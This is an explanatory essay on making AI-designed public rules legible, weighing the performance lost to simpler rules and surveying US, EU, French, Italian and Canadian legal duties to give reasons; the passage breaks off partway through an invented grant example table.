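# Making AI-designed public rules explainable, and what it costs in performance

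## What it means for a public rule to be explainable

A public rule is a general instruction that a public authority adopts and applies to everyone in the situation it covers. Income tax schedules, traffic signal timings and the conditions for a disability benefit are public rules. Officials have usually drafted them by hand, with help from economists, engineers and lawyers. AI systems can now also propose them, by searching a very large number of candidates for one that scores well on a stated goal. An AI-proposed rule is a general rule for citizens or officials that an AI system designed and a public authority may adopt.

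The highest-scoring candidate rule may be too complicated for citizens to understand or for the authority to defend. An authority that wants an explainable rule can replace it with a simpler one, or search only among simple rules from the start. Either way, the resulting rule may score lower. How much lower depends partly on which meaning of "explainable" the rule has to satisfy, because people use the word in several ways.

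### Deciding cases and designing rules

Much of the debate about AI in government concerns systems that help decide individual cases. In American administrative law, this work is called adjudication and is distinct from rulemaking, which produces general commands that resemble statutes. *Replacing Bureaucrats with Automated Sorcerers?* (Bell 2021) describes both at the US Social Security Administration. The agency has used machine learning to estimate how likely a disability claim is to succeed, and it moves the likely ones to the head of the line, though a judge still decides each claim. For one step of that decision, the agency has a rule in the form of a 1978 grid that gives a yes or no for each combination of age, education and capacity for physical effort.

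A rule can be as simple as a single sentence even if the process that designed it is opaque. An AI system that designs a rule finishes its work before the rule takes effect, whereas one that decides cases has to run for every case, and the claimant has to accept the result. If an AI system produced a new disability grid after millions of trials that nobody could retrace, claimants could still find their row and read off the answer.

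Thach, Sha and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models for Designing Participatory Budgeting Rules*, used AI in this second way. In participatory budgeting, residents vote on public projects and a rule turns the votes into a list of projects that the budget can cover. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, wrote candidate rules as computer code. The researchers scored each candidate and gave the better ones back to the model to build on. On more than 600 real cases from the United States, Canada, Poland and the Netherlands, the resulting rules generally produced more overall benefit for voters than handcrafted rules and were about as fair. A city that adopted one of them would need only the code and the ballots to run it, but residents might not be able to read the code.

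### How an AI system finds a rule

In *The AI Economist* (2020), Zheng, Trott and colleagues trained an AI system to set income tax rates. Their objective, the number the system was trained to increase, rewarded both equality and productivity, which conflict because taxes can discourage work. They could not test thousands of tax systems on a real country, so they built a computer simulation of an economy in which artificial workers gather wood and stone, trade, build houses and pay tax.

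The system learned by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. *Large Legislative Models* (2024) explains that the tax-setter observes the economy, picks a rate for each income bracket at the start of a tax period, and then receives rewards equal to the change in social welfare from one step to the next. Training makes the choices that led to high rewards more likely. The artificial workers were also learning, and they learned to avoid tax by shifting income between periods, so the tax-setter had to find rates that worked despite this avoidance.

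Training of this kind produces a learned policy, which maps situations to actions. The AI Economist stored its policy in a neural network. A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic steps whose result depends on thousands or even billions of numbers, called parameters, that are adjusted during training. Someone could read every parameter and still not know what tax rates would follow from a shortage of wood. The network is therefore a black box, meaning that people can see its outputs but cannot follow how it produces them. A decision tree stores a mapping in a form people can read, as long as the tree is small. It is a series of yes-or-no questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a result. A tree of depth two reaches a result after at most two questions.

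The tax rule was much simpler than the network that produced it. In any one period, it was a table with one rate per bracket, the same for every worker, so a taxpayer could work out the bill by hand. But the network set a new table each period based on the state of the simulated economy, and nobody could tell from its parameters why the rates had changed. If a government adopted one fixed table, citizens could follow the rule. If it let the network reset the rates every year, they could still check the current year's bill but could not predict the next year's.

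In simulation, the learned schedules improved the trade-off between equality and productivity by 16% over a leading formula from tax economics, by the measure Zheng and colleagues chose. In follow-up work, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), the researchers called the project a proof of concept, noted that their simulation leaves out many aspects of the real world, and declined to endorse its learned policies for actual policymaking.

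### Three demands on a rule

Some people who ask for an explanation of a public rule want to know how to follow it, others want to understand its result in one case, and others want to know why the authority adopted it. A rule can be explainable in one of these ways but not another.

The people a public rule binds must be able to follow it. A taxpayer needs to work out in advance what the rule requires, and Bell adds that the people a regulation protects need to know when they have grounds for a challenge. A rule is legible if the people it binds can read it, apply it to their own case and check the result without the model that produced it. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) take a similar test from the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, who asks whether a person can work through a model in their head from the inputs to the right output.

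Someone whom the authority has refused wants to know which facts counted against them and what would have changed the decision. US credit law requires lenders to give the principal reasons for a refusal, but these can be accurate and still not help. Selbst and Barocas retell a hypothetical from the legal scholar Winnie Taylor, in which a lender adds up points for eight factors and an applicant falls one point short. A better mark on any factor would have reversed the decision, so all eight are equally the reason. The applicant would learn far more from the scoring table and the size of the shortfall. A legible rule mostly meets this demand, because a person who can read the rule can find the condition they failed. But the reason for one refusal reveals little about how the rule treats anyone else.

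Courts and legislatures want to know why an authority chose one rule over another. In the United States, as Bell explains, the White House budget office reviews the costs and benefits of proposed regulations, and the public can comment on drafts. A 1960 aviation rule barred anyone who had reached 60 from piloting an airliner. Every pilot could follow the rule, and those it grounded could easily see why. The authority still had to defend the use of age, since many pilots over 60 had a far lower risk of heart attack than many younger ones. A rule based on several health factors would have grounded fewer safe pilots. An AI search is likely to find finer rules like this, but each added factor makes a rule harder to follow.

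### Too complex to read, or readable and strange

Selbst and Barocas distinguish two problems that often go by the same name. A model is inscrutable when its rules are "so complex, numerous, and interdependent that they defy practical inspection". It is nonintuitive when people can read its rules but can't make sense of the statistical relationships they rest on.

A real credit-scoring system that Taylor described in 1980 was already close to inscrutable. Applicants got 39 points if they had lived at their address for less than six months, 30 for six months to about a year and a half, and 27 for about one and a half to three and a half years. They had to stay for seven and a half years to get back to 39. No short statement such as "a longer stay helps" is true of this scale. The credit score had none of the properties that Selbst and Barocas say make a model easier to grasp: output that changes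 at a steady rate, moves in only one direction, makes no sudden jumps and depends on few variables. To explain the score, a lender would have to either summarise it and leave things out or print it in full and overwhelm most applicants. A learned policy can combine hundreds of interacting variables, which is far too complex for a printed table.

As an example of a nonintuitive relationship, Selbst and Barocas cite a finding that employees who installed a web browser other than the one that came with their computer stayed longer in their jobs. A hiring rule based on this finding would fit on one line, but nobody can say with confidence why the relationship holds. An executive at the company involved suggested that installing a browser is a sign of an informed consumer, but such explanations are easy to invent and can be wrong.

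A public authority would have trouble with such a rule. Bell imagines an agency that finds a correlation between truck accidents and drivers' credit scores, certain genomic markers and a family history of alcohol abuse. The agency turns the correlation into a simple grid and uses it to grant licences. Drivers could read the grid, but Bell expects that courts would strike it down as arbitrary unless the agency could show an intuitive or causal link to dangerous driving. Bell also notes that drivers would try to improve their credit scores instead of their driving. The prediction about courts concerns American ones, and the legal scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr, whom Bell cites, disagree with it.

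Simplifying a rule therefore reduces inscrutability but may not remove the strangeness, though it at least lets people see it. Selbst and Barocas describe a medical model that associated asthma with a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because asthma patients went to hospital sooner and received more attention, but using it to guide treatment would have been dangerous. Anyone with a passing knowledge of the two diseases could see that something was wrong. Had the model singled out skin cancer instead, doctors would not have known what to think. For cases like that, Selbst and Barocas look to records of the design process that show what the developers were trying to achieve, what constraints they worked under, and which options they rejected.

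### A rule that is its own explanation

An authority could also keep using the black box and publish a summary of it, which computer scientists call a post-hoc explanation. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that such a summary must be wrong in some cases, because if it always matched the black box, the authority could use the summary instead. Fidelity is the share of cases in which the summary gives the same answer as the black box, so a summary with 90% fidelity misleads one person in ten.

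Even a high-fidelity summary can reach the same answers as the model by a different route. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts arrests from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in the data, so a summary that used race could reproduce most of the predictions while giving a false account of how the model made them. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the model's behaviour, and plausible if it merely seems reasonable to a reader. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) warns that in legal settings an unfaithful explanation can give an impression of principled reasoning while hiding arbitrary patterns. There is no settled way to test for faithfulness, and according to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), the same explanation can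 pass one formal test and fail another. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) adds that two nearly identical cases with the same outcome can receive very different explanations, which is awkward for an authority that has to treat like cases alike.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) formalised part of this criticism in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. Suppose an outsider knows what the black box decided in one case. Let F₁ be the set of functions that would have given that decision. An explanation leaves a smaller set, F₂, of functions that fit both the decision and the explanation. The explanation is informative if Rad(F₂) < Rad(F₁), where Rad is Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of how easily a set of functions can fit random noise. Several popular methods fail this test when the function may be complex, including counterfactual explanations,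 which name a small change that would have reversed the decision, such as a slightly lower debt. SHAP, another popular method, gives each variable a share of the credit for a result. It is uninformative about decision trees in general but informative when the trees are shallow. An explanation can also become informative if the developer guarantees that it holds for a neighbourhood of similar cases.

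The theorem concerns explanations of single decisions. It doesn't rule out replacing the black box with the simple rule, which is the best course for public rules. The simple rule is then the one in force, so a disagreement between the two no longer makes the explanation false. Such disagreements may reduce performance, but an authority can measure any loss.

Rudin gives an example of an explainable rule that could replace COMPAS, a commercial score based on more than 130 factors that American courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. COMPAS is a black box mainly because its owner keeps it secret. An algorithm called CORELS searched for the best short list of if-then rules on data from Broward County, Florida, and found a list of three. It predicts arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three.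 The list is about as accurate as COMPAS and less prone to data-entry errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, more than half of all COMPAS questionnaires will contain an error. Anyone can follow the three rules and use them to explain a result, but being able to explain a rule doesn't settle whether a court is justified in treating young men differently from young women.

### How much to lose, and who should choose

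An authority that insists on a legible rule needs to know how much performance it loses. Rudin argues that there need not be a loss when the data consist of meaningful variables, and reports that the competing algorithms in a project on electrical failures in New York City differed by at most 1%. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) accepts that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants the black box, but cautions against assuming that a simple model is accurate without testing it. Selbst and Barocas are more doubtful, since a complex world may require complex models. Rudin's evidence also comes mostly from predictions about separate cases, whereas a tax schedule or a hospital payment rule changes how people behave. A small loss in prediction is therefore weak evidence that the loss would be small for such rules.

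How much performance is lost by using a readable rule depends on what the objective counts. *Code Evolution for Control* (2026) compared a neural network of about 10,000 parameters with a readable program written by a language model, using both to land a simulated spacecraft. The program's average reward was 67% of the network's, yet it landed successfully more often. The measured loss also depends on what the readable rule is compared with. *Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) searched only among hospital payment and management rules that an auditor can read line by line. In simulation, the best rule it found ended the practice of billing patients as sicker than they are, halved the number of patients turned away and kept most of the funds that a profit-oriented rule brought in. Because the search excluded neural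 networks, the study does not show how much better an unreadable rule might have done.

The other question is who should choose how much performance to give up. In the method behind CORELS the choice takes the form of a single number. The algorithm looks for the rule that minimises

error rate + λ × size,

where size is the number of rules in the list and λ (lambda) is the price of each one. With λ at 0.01, the algorithm adds a further rule only if it cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. Somebody has to set λ before the search begins, and by default that is the developer. Selbst and Barocas observe that questions about justifying a model are often questions of policy in disguise, and for a public rule this is plainly one of them. The value of λ fixes how many additional mistakes the public will bear for the sake of a shorter rule, and an agency, a legislature or the people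 whom the rule binds could each claim the right to set it.

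## Finding out which legal duties to give reasons apply

An authority that receives an AI-proposed rule should first list the laws that oblige it to give reasons, because those laws require different things. Some require a rule that people can read. Others require a record of why the authority chose the rule, and it can keep a good record even for a rule that nobody can read. Still others entitle a person to an explanation of a single decision. An authority that confuses these duties may give up performance for simplicity that no law requires, or publish a one-page rule and lose in court because it cannot show why it chose that rule.

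Four facts determine whether most of the listed duties apply: who issues the rule, whether it binds the public, whether a computer applies it without an official, and whether it can change after adoption. The American disability grid can serve as an example. Suppose, as before, that an AI system has proposed a new one-page version after a search that nobody could retrace.

### Justifying a rule in the United States

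For most federal rules, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires the agency to publish a notice of the proposed rule, take public comments, and issue the final rule with a "concise general statement" of its basis and purpose. The statement is usually long in practice. As the law professor Katherine Strandburg explains in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools* (2019), the agency sets out the problem, the facts and data it relied on, its answers to the main criticisms, and its reasons for rejecting alternatives. It also has to explain any later change, so an agency that let a neural network reset a standard every year would have to explain the change every year.

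The Act does not cover states or cities, which have their own procedures. It also exempts rules about benefits, grants, loans and contracts, although another statute or the agency's own regulations may impose the same steps. An agency would have to check whether they do before proposing a new disability grid.

Under *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), a court judges an agency's action only on the reasons the agency gave when it acted. The Securities and Exchange Commission had refused to let the managers of a utility company profit from shares they had bought while the company was reorganising. It relied on principles it thought earlier courts had established. The Supreme Court found that the earlier cases did not support the order, and it declined to uphold the order on other grounds the Commission might have given. An agency therefore cannot adopt a high-scoring grid first and leave its lawyers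 to work out later why the grid makes sense. The reasons must also be the real ones, since a court can reject a pretext.

*Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) concerned an order that carmakers fit either airbags or automatic seatbelts. The road safety agency withdrew the order before it took effect, because most carmakers planned to fit automatic belts that owners could easily detach. The Court held that the withdrawal was arbitrary, partly because the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone. An agency must examine the relevant data and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". Its decision is arbitrary if the agency relies on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, ignores an important aspect of the problem, gives an explanation that contradicts the evidence, or reaches a result too implausible to be attributed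 to its expertise.

None of this limits how complicated a rule may be. The requirement to consider alternatives can even work against a simple rule. An AI search rejects thousands of candidates, and an agency need not discuss each one. But if a rejected complex rule scored much better than the grid, a challenger will ask why the agency didn't choose it. The agency then needs a reason that its statute allows, such as easier administration or fewer mistakes by the officials who apply the rule. Courts give weight to such reasons. Strandburg cites a summary of the case law under which an agency can lose for overlooking alternatives that are less restrictive and "easily administered".

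When Strandburg wrote, courts generally deferred to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so a court will now decide for itself whether the statute permits the objective that the AI system maximised. If Congress told an agency to protect disabled people and the system minimised spending, the rule's success in cutting spending will not make it lawful.

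### Stating reasons in the European Union

Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires that legal acts "state the reasons on which they are based". It binds the EU's institutions, so a national ministry or a city has to check its own constitution and administrative law for a duty to give reasons.

The Court of Justice has long applied Article 296 lightly to general rules. Since *Beus* (1968), it has accepted a statement of the situation that led to the measure and the measure's aims. Once the main objective is clear, the institution does not have to justify every technical choice. If an AI system proposed a table of import duties, the Commission could probably satisfy the article without explaining each number.

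However, a short statement of reasons does not protect a badly designed rule. In 2004 Spain challenged a new EU support scheme for cotton growers. The Council of the EU had relied on a study of whether cotton would remain profitable, but the study left out some labour costs, and the institutions had not examined the effects on the firms that process raw cotton. The Court annulled the scheme in 2006 because the Council could not show that it had taken all the relevant factors into account. An AI-proposed rule would be open to the same challenge if its objective function left out a similar cost. Recording what the objective included is therefore prudent, even where the published reasons can be brief.

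### Publication and clarity

The duties discussed so far concern the case for a rule. Others concern its text, and the most basic is the duty to publish it. In 2005 staff at Vienna airport ordered a passenger, Gottfried Heinrich, off a plane because he had tennis racquets in his cabin baggage. The list of forbidden items was in an unpublished annex to an EU regulation. The Court of Justice held in *Heinrich* (2009) that the annex could not impose obligations on individuals. Similarly, a US agency must publish its general rules in the Federal Register, and it cannot enforce an unpublished one against someone who had no actual notice of it.

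Software makes this duty easy to break by accident, because a programmer who turns a rule into code may add to the rule. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2020) describes a benefits system in Colorado that applied more than 900 rules that the public had never had a chance to comment on. The system made caseworkers ask applicants whether they were beggars, which no law required. If an authority publishes the grid but runs separate code, it has to check that the two agree in every cell.

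Legal requirements of clarity are harder to apply. In *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926), the US Supreme Court said that a law is void for vagueness if people of ordinary intelligence have to guess at its meaning. Courts apply this doctrine most strictly to criminal law and restrictions on speech, and more loosely to economic regulation. It targets indeterminate language, whereas a learned policy gives an exact answer for every input. A published neural network might therefore survive a vagueness challenge even though nobody could predict what it would require of them, while a short rule could fail one if it depended on a phrase such as "adequate effort".

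The EU principle of legal certainty goes further by requiring rules to be clear, precise and predictable in their effects. In decision 2005-530 DC, the French Constitutional Council applied a related principle to complexity when it struck down a cap on the total tax breaks a household could claim. Taxpayers needed to work out the cap's effect in advance to make sensible choices, and the Council found the text too complicated for them to do so. It accepted that the public interest can justify some complexity, but found that it did not justify this much. The decision comes closer to a duty of simplicity than the American cases do. It also implies that an authority could defend a complicated rule by showing a large enough gain.

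In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the legal philosopher Lon Fuller gave the classic account of why such requirements matter. He listed eight ways to fail at making law, including keeping rules secret, making them unintelligible, changing them so often that people cannot plan, and letting officials act differently from the published text. Fuller's list is not binding law, but it is a useful check on an AI-proposed rule. An authority that publishes a simple summary while a black box makes the decisions fails this check because it acts differently from the published text. A network that resets the rule every few months may also fail, by changing it too often for people to plan.

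### Explaining automated decisions in the EU

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions that apply a rule to a person. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. Public authorities will mostly need the last exception. When an automated decision is made, Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

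An authority cannot easily avoid these articles by having an official approve the result. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the Court of Justice held in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. An official who routinely accepts a computer's recommendation would probably be in the same position as the lender.

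The leading case on what the explanation must contain is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified as CK because an automated assessment had found her creditworthiness too low. The credit agency told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court ruled that this was not enough for her to understand her score. When she tried to enforce the ruling, another court appointed an expert to determine what information the agency had to give her. This included the data used about her, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data earned the same value. So that she could check this information, the expert would also have required a list of scores that the same calculation produced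 in the six months before and after hers.

The Court of Justice instead required the agency to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using the person's data to reach the result, as quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that it must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is sufficient. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that a company claiming a trade secret cannot simply refuse, but must inform an authority or court, which then weighs the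 interests on each side.

The Court's suggestion resembles a counterfactual explanation, which Günther and colleagues found to be uninformative about complex functions. An authority with a black box could tell a claimant that a slightly higher age would have reversed the refusal, but this would reveal almost nothing about how the system treats anyone else. The same explanation is much more useful with the grid, because the claimant can check it by looking up the neighbouring cells.

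These articles apply in the same way whether or not AI designed the rule. The claimant has a right to an explanation if a computer applies the grid with no official involved, even though the whole rule fits on a page. Article 22 does not apply if an official looks up the row and makes the decision.

Article 86 of the AI Act applies to some decisions that officials make with the help of AI. According to *EU AI Act Article 86*, a person can ask the organisation using a high-risk AI system to explain the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential benefits. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, so it mostly covers decisions for which the GDPR gives no right to an explanation.

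The AI Act may still apply to an authority that uses a short rule. One of the Act's recitals excludes software that runs rules "defined solely by natural persons", but an AI system helped to define this grid. In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act and added a list of AI technologies for the bodies that certify systems. The list includes symbolic AI, expert systems, and systems based on search and optimisation, so the legislators did not limit AI to neural networks. An authority that runs the grid as software should assume that Article 86 may apply. The case for applying it is much weaker if an official reads the answer from a sheet of paper.

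The date Article 86 takes effect is also open to argument. The *EU AI Act* set 2 August 2026 as its general date of application, and Article 86 had no date of its own. The July amendment postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems in fields such as benefits to 2 December 2027. It did not postpone Article 86 by name, so on a literal reading the right has applied since August 2026. But the postponed provisions include most of Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk. An authority could argue that Article 86 covers no systems until Article 6 applies.

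Under the amended Article 111, the Act covers high-risk systems in use before the new date only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), by the law firm Cuatrecasas, notes that the legislators rejected a proposal to tie the start of the high-risk rules to the readiness of technical standards. Authorities can therefore plan around fixed dates, but as of December 2026 they would be unwise to refuse a request under Article 86 on timing alone.

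### Public algorithms in France, Italy and Canada

National law can be stricter than EU law about how public authorities use algorithms. In decision 2018-765 DC, the French Constitutional Council upheld, on several conditions, a law that let the administration make individual decisions by algorithm alone. The authority must define the rules and criteria in advance, tell the person that an algorithm made the decision, and disclose the algorithm's main characteristics on request. If it cannot disclose how the algorithm works without revealing a protected secret, it may not rely on the algorithm alone. It must also control the system well enough to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how the system handled their case.

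The Council also concluded from this that the administration may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation. This would rule out a network that kept learning from new claims and adjusted who qualified, but the authority could still adopt a grid that an AI system had designed once. It could also rerun the search every year, provided that it examined and approved each new version before using it.

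After a school reform in 2015, Italy's education ministry used software to assign teachers to posts across the country. Some teachers ended up in distant provinces while lower-ranked colleagues got the posts they had wanted, and nobody could tell them why. In April 2019, in judgment 2270, the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, treated the algorithm as a general administrative rule in mathematical form. It held that citizens and judges must be able to learn who built the algorithm, how they designed it, what priorities it applies and which data it uses. The authority must also provide an explanation that translates the technical formula into the legal rule behind it.

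The court developed these requirements in further rulings in December 2019. It held that a person must be able to check, confirm or overrule the algorithm's decision, and that the authority must guard against discrimination. It also rejected secrecy as a defence, reasoning that a company that supplies such a tool to a public authority accepts the transparency that public work requires.

The demand for a translation is hard to meet for a learned policy, because an accurate translation may be as long as the policy itself and a short one will be wrong in some cases. A legible rule is already in the form the court wants, but the Italian rulings still require an account of how the designers built it, so the authority cannot publish the grid without also explaining the search.

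Canada regulates the same matters through an internal instruction to federal departments, the 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making. A department must complete and publish an assessment of a system's impact before using it, tell people when it uses automation, and give those affected a meaningful explanation of how and why it reached the decision. The duties increase with the impact, and at the higher levels a person must make the final decision. The directive defines automated systems to include those that follow explicit rules as well as neural networks. The directive would therefore cover a computer that applied the grid, but the explanation would be easy to write.

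### Can an opaque tool survive review?

The American laws leave more doubt than the others about whether an agency could adopt a rule that nobody can read. The law professor Cary Coglianese and several co-authors have argued that existing doctrine would allow it. *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* (Coglianese and Lehr, 2019) describes a hypothetical system that sets limits on workers' exposure to chemicals, because the workplace safety agency cannot study every chemical by hand. The system would test many possible limits in simulated workplaces, accounting for whether employers comply, and select the one with the best results. People would still choose what counts as best and specify the trade-offs, such as between illness and the cost of controls.

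Coglianese and Lehr argue that courts would review those human choices. The agency would have to disclose the outcome that the system predicts and the objective it maximises, justify the trade-offs under its statute, answer significant comments and show that the system works as intended. It would not have to give an intuitive explanation of every result. They argue that courts do not look into officials' minds and have no more need to look inside a model. They compare an algorithm to a thermometer used by an inspector who fines a restaurant for storing food at the wrong temperature. The inspector has to show that the thermometer is accurate and was used properly.

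Their best precedent is *Alaska v. Lubchenco* (2011), about Cook Inlet's beluga whales. The federal fisheries agency had listed the whales as endangered after running more than 10,000 trials of a population model. The version it judged most realistic gave a 26% risk of extinction within 100 years. Alaska objected that the agency had picked one of 31 possible models without explaining why. The court upheld the listing, noting that independent scientists had reviewed the model and that Alaska had not proposed a better method. The court did not examine the model's inner workings or ask for the data.

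The case supports a narrower conclusion than Coglianese and Lehr draw. The agency's scientists had built a conventional statistical model and could say what each part of it did. The rule itself was easy to understand, since it listed one population of whales as endangered, and only the analysis behind it was complex. The precedent therefore helps an agency that wants to adopt an AI-designed grid more than one that wants to adopt a neural network.

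Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Assessing Automated Administration*, see no intrinsic legal barrier to AI in American administration. They expect that agencies can usually give adequate reasons by explaining in general terms how an algorithm works and what data it uses. They compare AI with the officials it would replace, who are also inconsistent, biased and opaque. But they say an agency needs a precisely stated goal and data that fit the people the system will affect, and that a court may well reject a system the agency has not properly tested.

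Legislatures and courts require officials to give reasons because officials are opaque and prone to error, so Strandburg thinks the comparison with human black boxes misses the purpose of the requirement. Writing reasons down exposes gaps and inconsistencies and lets outsiders find more. An opaque model interferes with this while the agency is still designing the rule, before any court is involved.

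Her main concern is cases that the designers did not foresee. People are fairly good at reading a rule and imagining where it will go wrong, but they cannot do this with a neural network. Testing helps less than it seems to, because the test data usually share the gaps in the training data. Her example is the model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. The researchers had trained a neural network that did very well in testing. The medical experts on the project could in principle have foreseen the problem with asthma, but they did not. The team found it only because they had also built a less accurate, readable model from the same data. The network had presumably learned the same false lesson, and nobody could tell what other false lessons it had learned.

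Officials also need to know the basis for a rule if they may depart from it. Strandburg points out that a judge can apply a fixed blood alcohol limit without knowing how the legislature arrived at it, but a judge who may depart from a recommended prison sentence cannot sensibly decide whether to do so without knowing which factors went into the recommendation. An opaque tool therefore pushes an agency towards rigid rules, because its officials cannot tell when an exception makes sense.

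Notice and comment raises a more strictly legal problem. When an agency publishes an ordinary rule, anyone can work out how it would treat any imaginable case and object. An agency cannot publish an opaque model in a form that allows this. Strandburg accepts that if the law requires such detail, agencies cannot include opaque models in their rules. She does not favour such a strict reading, because it might lead agencies to pretend that their models are not rules. She would instead have agencies publish everything they can explain about the tool, including which criteria it automates, what outcome it predicts, which facts it considers and how officials should use the result. They would put information about the training data and the tests in the rulemaking record.

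The two sides therefore agree about much of what an agency should disclose, but disagree about what the disclosure achieves. Coglianese and his co-authors argue that it satisfies the law, which is a plausible reading of the doctrine given how much courts defer to agencies on technical predictions. Strandburg argues that it makes the agency accountable but leaves the rule more likely to fail in unusual cases. Both can be right, because a lawful rule can still be worse than one people could read and criticise.

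Calo and Citron argue that courts defer to agencies because of their expertise, and that an agency that buys a tool it does not understand may have none. Neither position fully solves this problem. In 2016 Arkansas replaced nurses' assessments of disabled people's home care with an algorithm. It cut the care of an amputee on the ground that the person had "no foot problems". Officials admitted in court that they did not know how the system worked, and its developers could not or would not explain it. That agency could not have made the disclosures that Coglianese and Lehr describe. One remedy is to require disclosure in the contract. Brauneis and Goodman (2018), in *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City*, conclude that contractors must tell the agency enough about how they developed an algorithm, and that the agency must generate its own records of its objectives and tests.

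### What changes when people can read the rule

Most of Strandburg's objections are much weaker against an AI-designed grid. The agency can publish every cell, and a disability group can run its members' cases through the grid and report the ones that come out badly. An official can see which facts the grid ignores and judge whether a claimant's situation calls for an exception. But the published grid does not show everything about how it was designed. For example, if no good data existed on who could actually work, the AI system might have learned from past decisions to award benefits instead. The grid would then reproduce old mistakes, and a reader might not notice. Strandburg's rulemaking record would reveal the choice of data, so a legible rule needs that record as much as an opaque one does.

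Coglianese and Lehr's position is easier to defend for the grid than for a network, but the agency has to disclose the same things for both. It still has to justify the objective and the trade-offs and show that the grid performs as the agency claims.

The remaining dispute is over whether an agency can justify strange cells in the grid. For example, the grid might accept claimants aged 48 and 49, refuse those aged 50 to 52, and accept everyone older, with education and physical capacity held equal. The agency could say only that the pattern reduced errors in the data. Coglianese and Lehr hold that an agency does not need a causal or intuitive link to justify its decision. Bell, who predicted that courts would strike down truck licences based on credit scores, holds that it needs one. The "rational connection" in *State Farm* could support either view, depending on whether a court accepts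 good test results as the connection. Neither side can cite a ruling on a rule that an AI system designed. A cautious agency would look for independent evidence that the pattern is real. If it found none, it could smooth the pattern out and record the loss in accuracy.

The table shows how each duty applies to the grid. Except for Italy's, the duties in the table's last five rows apply only if a computer makes the decisions or helps an official make them.

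| Duty | Who owes it, and to whom | What it mainly requires | What would satisfy it for an AI-designed grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative Procedure Act | US federal agencies, to the public | A record | The full grid in the notice, answers to the main comments, and a statement of basis and purpose |
| *Chenery* and *State Farm* | US federal agencies, to the courts | A record | Reasons given at adoption that connect the evidence to the grid and address obvious alternatives, including a more complex rule that scored better |
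| Article 296 TFEU | EU institutions, to the people concerned and the Court of Justice | A short record | The situation that led to the grid and its aims, with the basic facts ready in case of a challenge |
| Publication, vagueness and legal certainty | Authorities that bind the public, to the people bound | A published and clear rule | Every cell in print, defined terms, and software that matches the published text |
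| GDPR Articles 15 and 22 | The organisation responsible for the automated decision, to the person concerned | An explanation of a single decision | The data used, the cell that applied, and how different data would have changed the result |
| AI Act Article 86 | The organisation using a high-risk system, to the person concerned | An explanation of a single decision | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
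| French decision 2018-765 DC | The French administration, to the person concerned | Control of the system and an explanation of a single decision | A grid that changes only when the authority approves a new version, with a detailed explanation of how it applied to the person |
| Italian rulings of 2019 | Italian authorities, to citizens and courts | A readable rule and a record | The grid in legal terms, an account of its design and data, and an official who can overrule it |
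| Canada's directive | Federal departments, to the people affected | An explanation of a single decision and a published assessment | An impact assessment before launch, notice of automation, and an explanation of how and why the department decided |

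## Setting the objective and measuring the loss

To defend a simple rule against a complex one that scored better, an authority has to know how much performance it gives up. This loss is the difference between the two scores, so the authority can make the same simple rule's loss look small or large by changing the objective or the rules it is compared with.

### Two formulas

The score of a rule is the value it reaches on the stated objective, written here as V(rule). The benchmark is the best value that any search reaches with no limit on complexity, which in practice is usually the black box's score. The existing rule is whatever applies now, even if that means no rule at all. The loss can then be expressed in two ways:

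cost of legibility = benchmark − V(legible rule)

retained gain = [V(legible rule) − V(existing rule)] ÷ [benchmark − V(existing rule)]

The loss is in the objective's units, such as euros, and dividing it by the benchmark gives a percentage. The retained gain is 100% if the legible rule does as well as the black box and 0% if it does no better than the existing rule. All the scores have to come from the same objective and data.

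Suppose a city wants to decide which households should get grants for heating improvements. For each of four kinds of household, it has estimated the benefit of a grant minus its cost, in euros. The numbers are invented.

| Kind of household | Number per 100 | Net benefit per grant | Total if all of them get a grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income and poorly insulated | 20 | +100 | +2,000 |
| Low income only | 30 | +10 | +300 |
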